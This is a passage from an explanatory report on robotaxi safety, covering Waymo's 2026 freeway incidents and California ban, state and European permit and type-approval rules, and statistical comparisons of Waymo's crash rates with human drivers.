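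After the repair, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

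On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state, a decision it announced on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction crews were working. The DMV noted that this had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

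Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from all freeways, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets and continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

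Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo has not finished a remedy for it. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car had been following a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

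At the end of November, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways. To get the restriction lifted, the company must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

### Voluntary recalls and quick fixes

In its defence, Waymo says that it reports its own problems and acts on them. After the June recall, it told CNBC that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, notified state and federal regulators, and decided to file a voluntary recall, according to The Washington Times. In November it called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the closed-lane cases had caused no collisions or injuries.

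Much of this is true. The recall files show nothing like Cruise's silence about the dragging or Toyota's concealment of its sticking pedals. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways one day after the Bay Area incidents, without a regulator's order.

But Waymo deserves only limited credit for issuing "voluntary" recalls, because most manufacturers' recalls are voluntary in that sense. Waymo was also slower to stop in November than in May. Its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes on 9 November, four days after the incident near Burlingame, and it announced the nationwide withdrawal only after California had acted.

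The absence of collisions is also weak reassurance. If one in ten entries into a closed lane ended in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance (0.9^11) of no collisions in eleven entries, the number Waymo reported for the autumn. This calculation assumes the entries were independent, which they probably weren't, so the evidence is even weaker. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

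The most detailed criticism is Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. He argued that for each of three problems (school buses, floods and construction zones), Waymo had tried a quick fix, kept operating, and then had more incidents. He also objected that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he accepted that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. He thought a company that put safety first would have investigated urgently after the first car entered a construction zone on 11 April, instead of waiting until five more had done the same.

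The evidence for his argument is strong for construction zones, where seven cars entered closed lanes about a month after Waymo's first changes. It is weaker for floods, because the recall filing lists only one event, four days before Waymo's decision. But Waymo described its new flood restrictions as "additional", which implies that it already had some and that they had not been enough. The autumn incidents strengthened his case, because by then Waymo had issued a formal recall and new software, not just a quick fix.

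Koopman also asks why Waymo doesn't treat a quick fix as a recall from the start. In the school bus case, the company finished repairing its cars 15 days before it decided they had a defect requiring a recall. NHTSA had raised the same issue with Tesla in 2021. With an earlier recall, school districts would have learned what was wrong while they were deciding how to respond, though Waymo's cars would not have been repaired sooner.

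### Why a learned system may resist patching

A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, the numerical settings it acquires in training. Engineers can't repair it by changing one faulty instruction, so they often add examples of the right behaviour and train it again.

The network may then learn something narrower than they intended. If most of the new examples show lanes closed with a long row of cones and a flashing arrow, the car may still misread a closure marked by a few widely spaced cones and a parked truck. Training can also change behaviour that was already good, because the same weights contribute to many decisions.

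A fixed rule, such as "never enter a closed lane", avoids some of these problems, but it works only if the car recognises the closure. Waymo's validation layer has the same limit. Making the car more sensitive can also be dangerous, because a car that treats every stray cone as a closure might brake hard in fast traffic and be hit from behind.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how much this explains the failed repairs. Koopman only asks whether Waymo recently moved to end-to-end learning, and Waymo says it does not rely on a pure end-to-end system. The school-bus fault came from two features that interacted badly, which also happens in hand-written software. In Austin, a person gave the wrong answer. Temporary road closures vary so much that any software would find them difficult to handle.

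Waymo's long freeway testing may also have hidden the weakness. The June recall covers versions of the driving system going back to March 2022, so the weakness probably existed long before the public rides, but a specialist in the driver's seat who saw a closure ahead would have steered away from it. Waymo makes the same point about Tesla's supervised miles.

### More cars, more rare errors

The expected number of incidents is the error rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, an American who drives about 13,000 miles a year would encounter it once in more than 700 years. Waymo's fleet, which was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, would have encountered it about every five weeks. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, it had a report of only one incident, but it judged from the fleet's mileage and its discussions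 with Waymo that there had probably been others.

Waymo's cars run identical software, so their errors also cluster. They entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026, and 18 of those entries happened on four days. A confusing closure can mislead one Waymo car after another until somebody intervenes, whereas it may mislead only a few human drivers, because they make different mistakes from one another.

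Rare faults show up sooner in a large fleet, and one good correction improves every car. But growth is safe only if Waymo's corrections work and come soon enough to offset the added miles. The company reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000. NHTSA estimated that it had about 2,000 cars in October 2025, which, at about 2 million miles a week for the whole fleet, implies roughly 1,000 miles per car. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would occur twice a week in a fleet of 20,000. Waymo would have to make the fault ten times rarer per mile just to keep the number of incidents at its 2025 level.

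## Permission to operate: state permits, federal certification and type approval

California could take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026 because Waymo needed the state's permission to run them. Texas did not require such permission until May 2026, and the federal government still doesn't. Permit records show what officials let a company do, what the company had to disclose first and how quickly officials acted when something went wrong. They are poor evidence of how safely a company's cars drive, since a company without a permit may have failed to qualify or may never have applied.

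### California's three permits

California began issuing permits for testing with a safety operator in 2014 and added permits for driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The 2018 rules did not require a company to obtain the permits in that order, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

California's revised rules of 28 April 2026 require a company to test for 50,000 miles with an operator and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks, which California had previously barred, must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

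For cars, 50,000 miles of testing is a low requirement. At its October 2025 pace, Waymo's fleet drove that far in a little over four hours. Testing over that distance will reveal clumsy driving, but probably not a fault that appears once in 10 million miles.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the applicant to submit a safety case covering malfunctions, the shortcomings of a system that works as built, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the voluntary self-assessments that companies send to NHTSA, which does not approve or comment on them. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make those assessments compulsory and evaluate them, which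 is similar to what California now does for its own roads.

The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury before it grants a deployment permit. The rules don't define the phrase, so officials can respond to evidence nobody foresaw, but applicants can't be sure what evidence will be enough.

Once a company has a deployment permit, it needs new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different hours or days, the removal of a restriction such as one on driving in fog, and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph. Each change generally requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 test miles.

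New driving software is not on the list. The Waymo release of August 2025 that led cars to pass stopped school buses changed none of the seven listed items, so even the 2026 rules would not have required the DMV to approve it. The rules also require a manufacturer to certify that it will issue updates at least annually or as needed for safety, and privately owned cars may not drive themselves until they have installed the available updates. California therefore regulates where and when a system drives much more closely than it regulates the system's code.

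### When California can stop a company

The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit with 30 days' notice for reasons that include lapsed insurance, misleading information and failure to answer its questions. It can act immediately if a company has misrepresented the safety of its system or deployed functions it never disclosed, or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company may request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime.

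An open federal recall of the driving system is another ground for immediate suspension. This gives companies an awkward incentive to repair the affected cars before filing a recall, because filing without a remedy exposes the cars to suspension and repairing them first may avoid it. Waymo has often filed after making repairs, though there is no evidence that this rule was the reason. In the flood recall, it filed before it had a permanent fix.

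Until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanctions were suspension and revocation, according to the Assembly's paper. When the DMV wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, it needed the company's agreement. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a smaller operational design domain (ODD) or the return of a safety operator. The freeway restriction on Waymo shows why this helps. If officials could only have suspended the whole service, they would have had to choose between halting hundreds of thousands of rides a week and letting the cars keep entering construction zones.

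The revised rules also require companies with deployed fleets to report crashes, miles, system failures and cars stuck in traffic. Previously, companies had to send the DMV crash and disengagement reports only for cars under testing permits, so the requirement ended just as the public began riding, though companies sent crash data anyway. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

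### Arizona and Texas

Arizona required no permit when Uber arrived. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, Governor Ducey began requiring companies that ran cars with nobody aboard to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could obey traffic law and could come to a safe stop if the system failed. This requirement did not apply to Uber's car, which had an operator. The legislature put similar rules into law in 2021.

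Texas went further in 2017, when it allowed driverless cars without a permit and barred cities from regulating them. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, introduced a state authorisation for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and the state began enforcing it on 28 May 2026. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what the applicant must acknowledge, including that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, comply with federal law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. The applicant must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. Texas requires no test miles or safety case. The authorisation is free and never expires. EVMagz, a trade site, reports that Tesla appeared on the state's list the day enforcement began.

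Texas can restrict or revoke an authorisation if a company's driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department first notifies the company and gives it time to correct the problem. It issues a decision only if the company fails to certify that it has done so, and the company can then appeal. The department describes no faster procedure for an emergency.

This procedure would probably have done little about the Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin. Waymo believed its November 2025 update had fixed the problem and could have certified that in good faith, but the violations continued. Still, the law is an improvement for the school district, which at the time could only ask Waymo to stop.

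In August 2026 Nevada approved Tesla, Waymo and a third company, Aviari, to carry paying passengers around Las Vegas, but capped each fleet for the first year. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives the caps as 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. Waymo has far more driverless experience than Tesla, so the caps evidently don't reflect the companies' records.

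### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without a testing permit. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because they needed an operator's constant attention. The DMV replied that the cars were test vehicles and told Uber to apply for a permit. Uber refused again two days after the launch, Fortune reported in *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

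On 21 December 2016, the California DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber stopped the service and sent the cars by truck the next day to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

The permit was fairly easy to obtain. The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) quotes the DMV as saying it could issue one in less than 72 hours once an application was complete. Uber received one the following March. The company seems to have objected on principle to needing a permit, and perhaps also to the reports on crashes and disengagements that permit holders had to file.

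Elaine Herzberg probably would still have been killed if Arizona had required the permit California offered at the time. That permit required trained operators and regular reports, but not a second person in the car or any review of how the software handled jaywalkers. The 2026 rules would have given officials a better chance of preventing her death, because a safety case must cover the limits of a system even when it works as built, and those should have included its handling of pedestrians away from crosswalks.

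### Tesla's permits and its product names

Tesla makes much the same argument that Uber did, with a better legal basis. California's permit rules exclude driver assistance (Level 2), so customers can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) anywhere in the state without Tesla holding a permit. Its Bay Area ride service also has a person in the driver's seat, so the state treats it as a car service with human drivers.

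The California DMV's (2026) list, updated in October and November 2026, shows Tesla with only a permit to test with a safety operator. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz may deploy their vehicles. Mercedes may do so only on specified highways, in daytime, at up to 40 mph and with a driver in the seat.

Tesla has barely used its permit. It logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026). CBT News puts its total since 2016 at 562 miles. The miles its customers drive with Full Self-Driving on don't count, because legally a person is driving. As of early 2026 Tesla had not taken the first step towards getting approval for a driverless service in California, though Elon Musk has repeatedly said that the service awaits only the regulators' approval.

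The DMV did have some power over Tesla, because it licenses companies to make and sell cars. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also cited a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the names were protected speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

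An administrative judge found against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

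Tesla responded publicly that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem" (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). This is a weak defence, because a driver misled by the name into trusting the car has no reason to complain until it crashes.

In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so no suspension took place. Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada. Tesla also sued to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely. The case led Tesla to change its product names more than four years after the advertisements the DMV cited. It never involved testing how well the software drives.

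### The Cybercab and self-certification

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began offering rides in a few of the cars in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that Tesla had certified the cars as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA wants to see the process and technical data behind that claim, and in particular how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply.

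The word "applicable" matters because many of the standards assume a human driver. A rule about the force needed on a brake pedal makes little sense for a car that has no pedal. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which takes time and usually limits the number of cars. Or it can conclude that the rule doesn't apply and certify the car anyway, as Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did with its own car. NHTSA investigated Zoox for several years, then gave it an exemption and closed the case in August 2025.

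Tesla may well be right about some or all of the standards, and the audit is not a finding against the company. But even if the audit finds no violations, that would not show that the Cybercab drives safely, because no federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. Texas doesn't fill the gap, since its authorisation rests partly on Tesla's own statement that it complies with federal law. Passengers in Austin were therefore relying on what Tesla had told the federal and state governments, and the federal check began only when the service did.

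### European type approval

European approval authorities mostly apply United Nations regulations to driving automation. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping (Level 3). It first allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

This system delayed some products and helped others. Audi announced a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in 2017, couldn't get it approved because no regulation covered it, and dropped it in 2020. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021 and began selling it there in May 2022, the year before it reached American customers. A European company whose system meets a written standard can get one approval that other countries recognise. In the United States, Mercedes had to approach each state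 separately, which it later gave as a reason for dropping the feature.

Tesla, by contrast, has struggled to get its driver-assistance software approved in Europe. Older UN steering rules limited how Autopilot could change lanes there. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", and requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged. Its first version did not let these systems initiate manoeuvres, as Full Self-Driving constantly does. Tesla therefore turned to Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. One country can grant a provisional approval for its own roads while the EU decides. Tesla was still seeking exemptions in 2026, more than five years after the first American customers received the Full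 Self-Driving beta.

European rules also cover software updates, which California's permits largely leave out. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. This requires the manufacturer to look for the effects of a change before release, although it could still miss a bad interaction between two features, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations.

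### How quickly officials acted

| Case | Trigger | Days to action | Scope | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, California, 2016 | Testing without a permit | 7 from launch | Registrations of 16 cars | Uber moved the cars to Arizona |
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Pedestrian's death | 8 | All its testing in the state | Uber closed its Arizona operation |
| Pony.ai, California, 2021 | Driverless test car hit a road divider and a sign | About 22 | Driverless testing | Permit to test with an operator restored in late 2022 |
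| Cruise, California, 2023 | Pedestrian dragged; company silent about it | 22 | Driverless testing and deployment | Never lifted; General Motors stopped funding the service |
| Tesla, California, 2025 | Misleading product names | More than 1,600 from the first cited advertisements | 30-day dealer suspension, never imposed | Tesla dropped "Autopilot" |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | Repeated entry into closed freeway lanes | 177 from the first Bay Area incidents, 2 from the latest | Driverless freeway driving | Still in force at the end of November |

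Officials acted within about three weeks of a single conspicuous crash but took much longer to respond to a pattern of problems. Their speed depended partly on their powers, because they can suspend a testing permit at once but a marketing case has to go through a hearing. None of these actions began with officials spotting a danger in companies' routine reports.

### Do permits cost lives?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that caution about self-driving cars has been deadly. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have set national rules and overridden some state ones. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but they believe earlier and wider use of self-driving cars would have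 saved many lives. They warn that too much caution can create an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of the delay.

Delay has directly led to few additional deaths so far, because the fleets have been small. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about 100 million miles a year, and American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles on average. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, keeping the whole fleet parked for a year would have led to about one additional death. Frazier and Thierer could fairly answer that losing a year early also postpones all later safety gains. If automation eventually prevents 10,000 deaths a year, reaching that point a year late means 10,000 more people die.

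That answer is right only if permits are what hold the industry back, and the states' experience suggests that they mostly haven't. Arizona allowed testing from 2015 and Texas allowed driverless cars from 2017, but Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix until 2020, and Tesla didn't start in Austin until 2025. The companies evidently needed those years to make the technology work. California had more than a million Waymo trips a month by September 2025, despite having the most demanding rules in the country.

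Outright bans are harder to defend. California kept driverless trucks off its roads until 2026, while Aurora was already hauling freight without drivers in Texas. The old rules barred these trucks regardless of the evidence, whereas a car company with a good system only had to apply for a permit. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed.

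## Crash rates and how many miles are needed to prove safety

Only counts of crashes and miles driven can show whether self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo has now driven far enough to support a firm conclusion about injuries on city streets. Deaths are much rarer, and the evidence about them is still limited.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths happen independently of one another, the chance of this clean record is e^(−*rn*). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the fleet less than a 5% chance of its record. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

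e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

A fleet must drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles.

The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and found that 275 million miles were needed. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10, which lowers the requirement to about 272 million miles.

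A death raises the upper bound, so the fleet needs more miles to bring it back down:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the death rate | Miles needed to get below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 705 million |

The first death therefore adds about 160 million miles.

A good fleet can also fail this test through bad luck. A fleet 20% safer than the average driver has only a 9% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death, and even one 80% safer has only a 55% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it was better, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

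*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly affects the two figures above, because such a fleet would average more than 40 deaths over 5 billion miles. It matters more for a much safer car. By the exact calculation, a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of driving 572 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to prove it safer than human drivers.

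### Old miles and new software

These calculations assume that one driver covered all the miles. A company that makes a major change to its driving software has in effect changed the driver. If the new version had nothing in common with the old one, the count would start again from zero. Usually the two are related, so the old miles are worth something, and one could count each of them as a fraction *w* of a new one:

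effective miles = new miles + *w* × old miles

If a company has 250 million old miles and 20 million new ones, and each old mile counts half as much as a new one (*w* = 0.5), it has 145 million effective miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is about 2.1 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But nobody can measure *w* in advance, and a modest software change may matter a great deal, as it did in the Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses.

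Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per release for reliable statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. The second point is correct. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million driverless miles. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, an increase of about 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace, a single release would take 16 months to drive 272 million miles, and Waymo updates its software far more often than that.

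Waymo's fleet averages two or three injury crashes a week. If a new version doubled that rate, the increase would probably show within about a month of the version reaching the whole fleet. A doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years because deaths are much rarer.

### The Standing General Order

Most public crash counts for self-driving cars come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

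The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the crash involved an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies when any vehicle had to be towed. The company must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or in some circumstances if it is less.

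The 2025 amendment relaxed several rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. ADS companies also had to report almost any physical contact. Makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash whose only serious consequence was a tow, according to ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025). A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore be due only to the rule changes.

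Dropping trivial scrapes from the reports makes sense, because they made serious crashes harder to find and made driverless cars look worse than human drivers, who rarely report them. Dropping Level 2 tow-away crashes is harder to justify, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag, and NHTSA uses these reports to look for defects.

The order's biggest gap is that companies don't have to report mileage. Without it, nobody can calculate a company's crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. An outsider would need the software version to judge whether an update had made the cars more dangerous.

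The crash files also contain duplicate records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and several firms may report the same crash. Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity, because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

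NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or false report. But the agency still relies largely on companies to report honestly, and Cruise left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The three-year order will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its newest data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

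| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts in a separate step. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

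That benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo makes two main adjustments. It raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are much more dangerous than others. After these adjustments, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

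Time of day matters too, because robotaxis are busy late at night. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) adjusted for both place and time over 127 million miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77–88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80–93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78–100%). These results are close to those in the table, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come from driving at quiet times.

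The data page updates peer-reviewed work, using the same methods. The latest such study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

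Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers in deaths alone, so it doesn't give a separate figure for them. Teoh and colleagues counted each time a human driver was in a fatal crash on comparable roads, and found 4,895 cases over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

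Waymo's three crashes in the most serious category include any fatal ones, but its data page doesn't give the number of fatal crashes. If none were fatal, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were, the bound is 2.9, above the human rate. Waymo also leaves crashes out of this category when it can't obtain the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 91%, but two more deaths would considerably change the conclusion about deaths.

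### What independent researchers found

Waymo's staff wrote its main crash studies and chose the methods. They also publish the data, so outsiders can repeat the work. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, studied the years 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

The three researchers read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes, across all companies, met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

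The data were too limited for some other comparisons. Waymo's three police-reportable crashes with cyclists put its rate slightly above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Results by city also depended on the benchmark. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The human figures for San Francisco included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

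This check was not fully independent. It relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies. The descriptions are the larger concern. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to crash reports from all ADS companies. In 46% of the crashes where the company's form listed a police agency, the model classified the crash as not worth reporting and the description didn't mention the police.

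Teoh and colleagues also found that 16% of the crashes they had excluded as too minor had some police involvement. Applying that share to Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes adds about 49 to its total. Its crash rate would then be 44% below the human rate, a much smaller advantage but still a large one.

The choice of benchmark makes a similar difference. Waymo puts the human injury rate at 3.77 crashes per million miles. The institute puts it at 1.49, without correcting for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo also counts more of its own injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles against the institute's 0.28. The harshest comparison these figures allow is roughly Waymo's own 0.67 against the institute's human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, although the two sources cover different years and mixes of cities.

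Many robotaxis carry nobody, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The similar drop in crashes where airbags deployed is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

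A more basic objection is that an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a low standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving newer cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This comparison accounts for the advantage of driving a modern car, but the human group still includes drunk drivers.

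Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The true reduction in injury crashes may be smaller than the 82% Waymo reports, but it is probably more than 50%. The results don't extend to freeways, which all of these comparisons exclude, or to other companies.

### What Tesla's figures can show

The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. For Tesla's taxis, one usable figure is the company's announcement of 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business.

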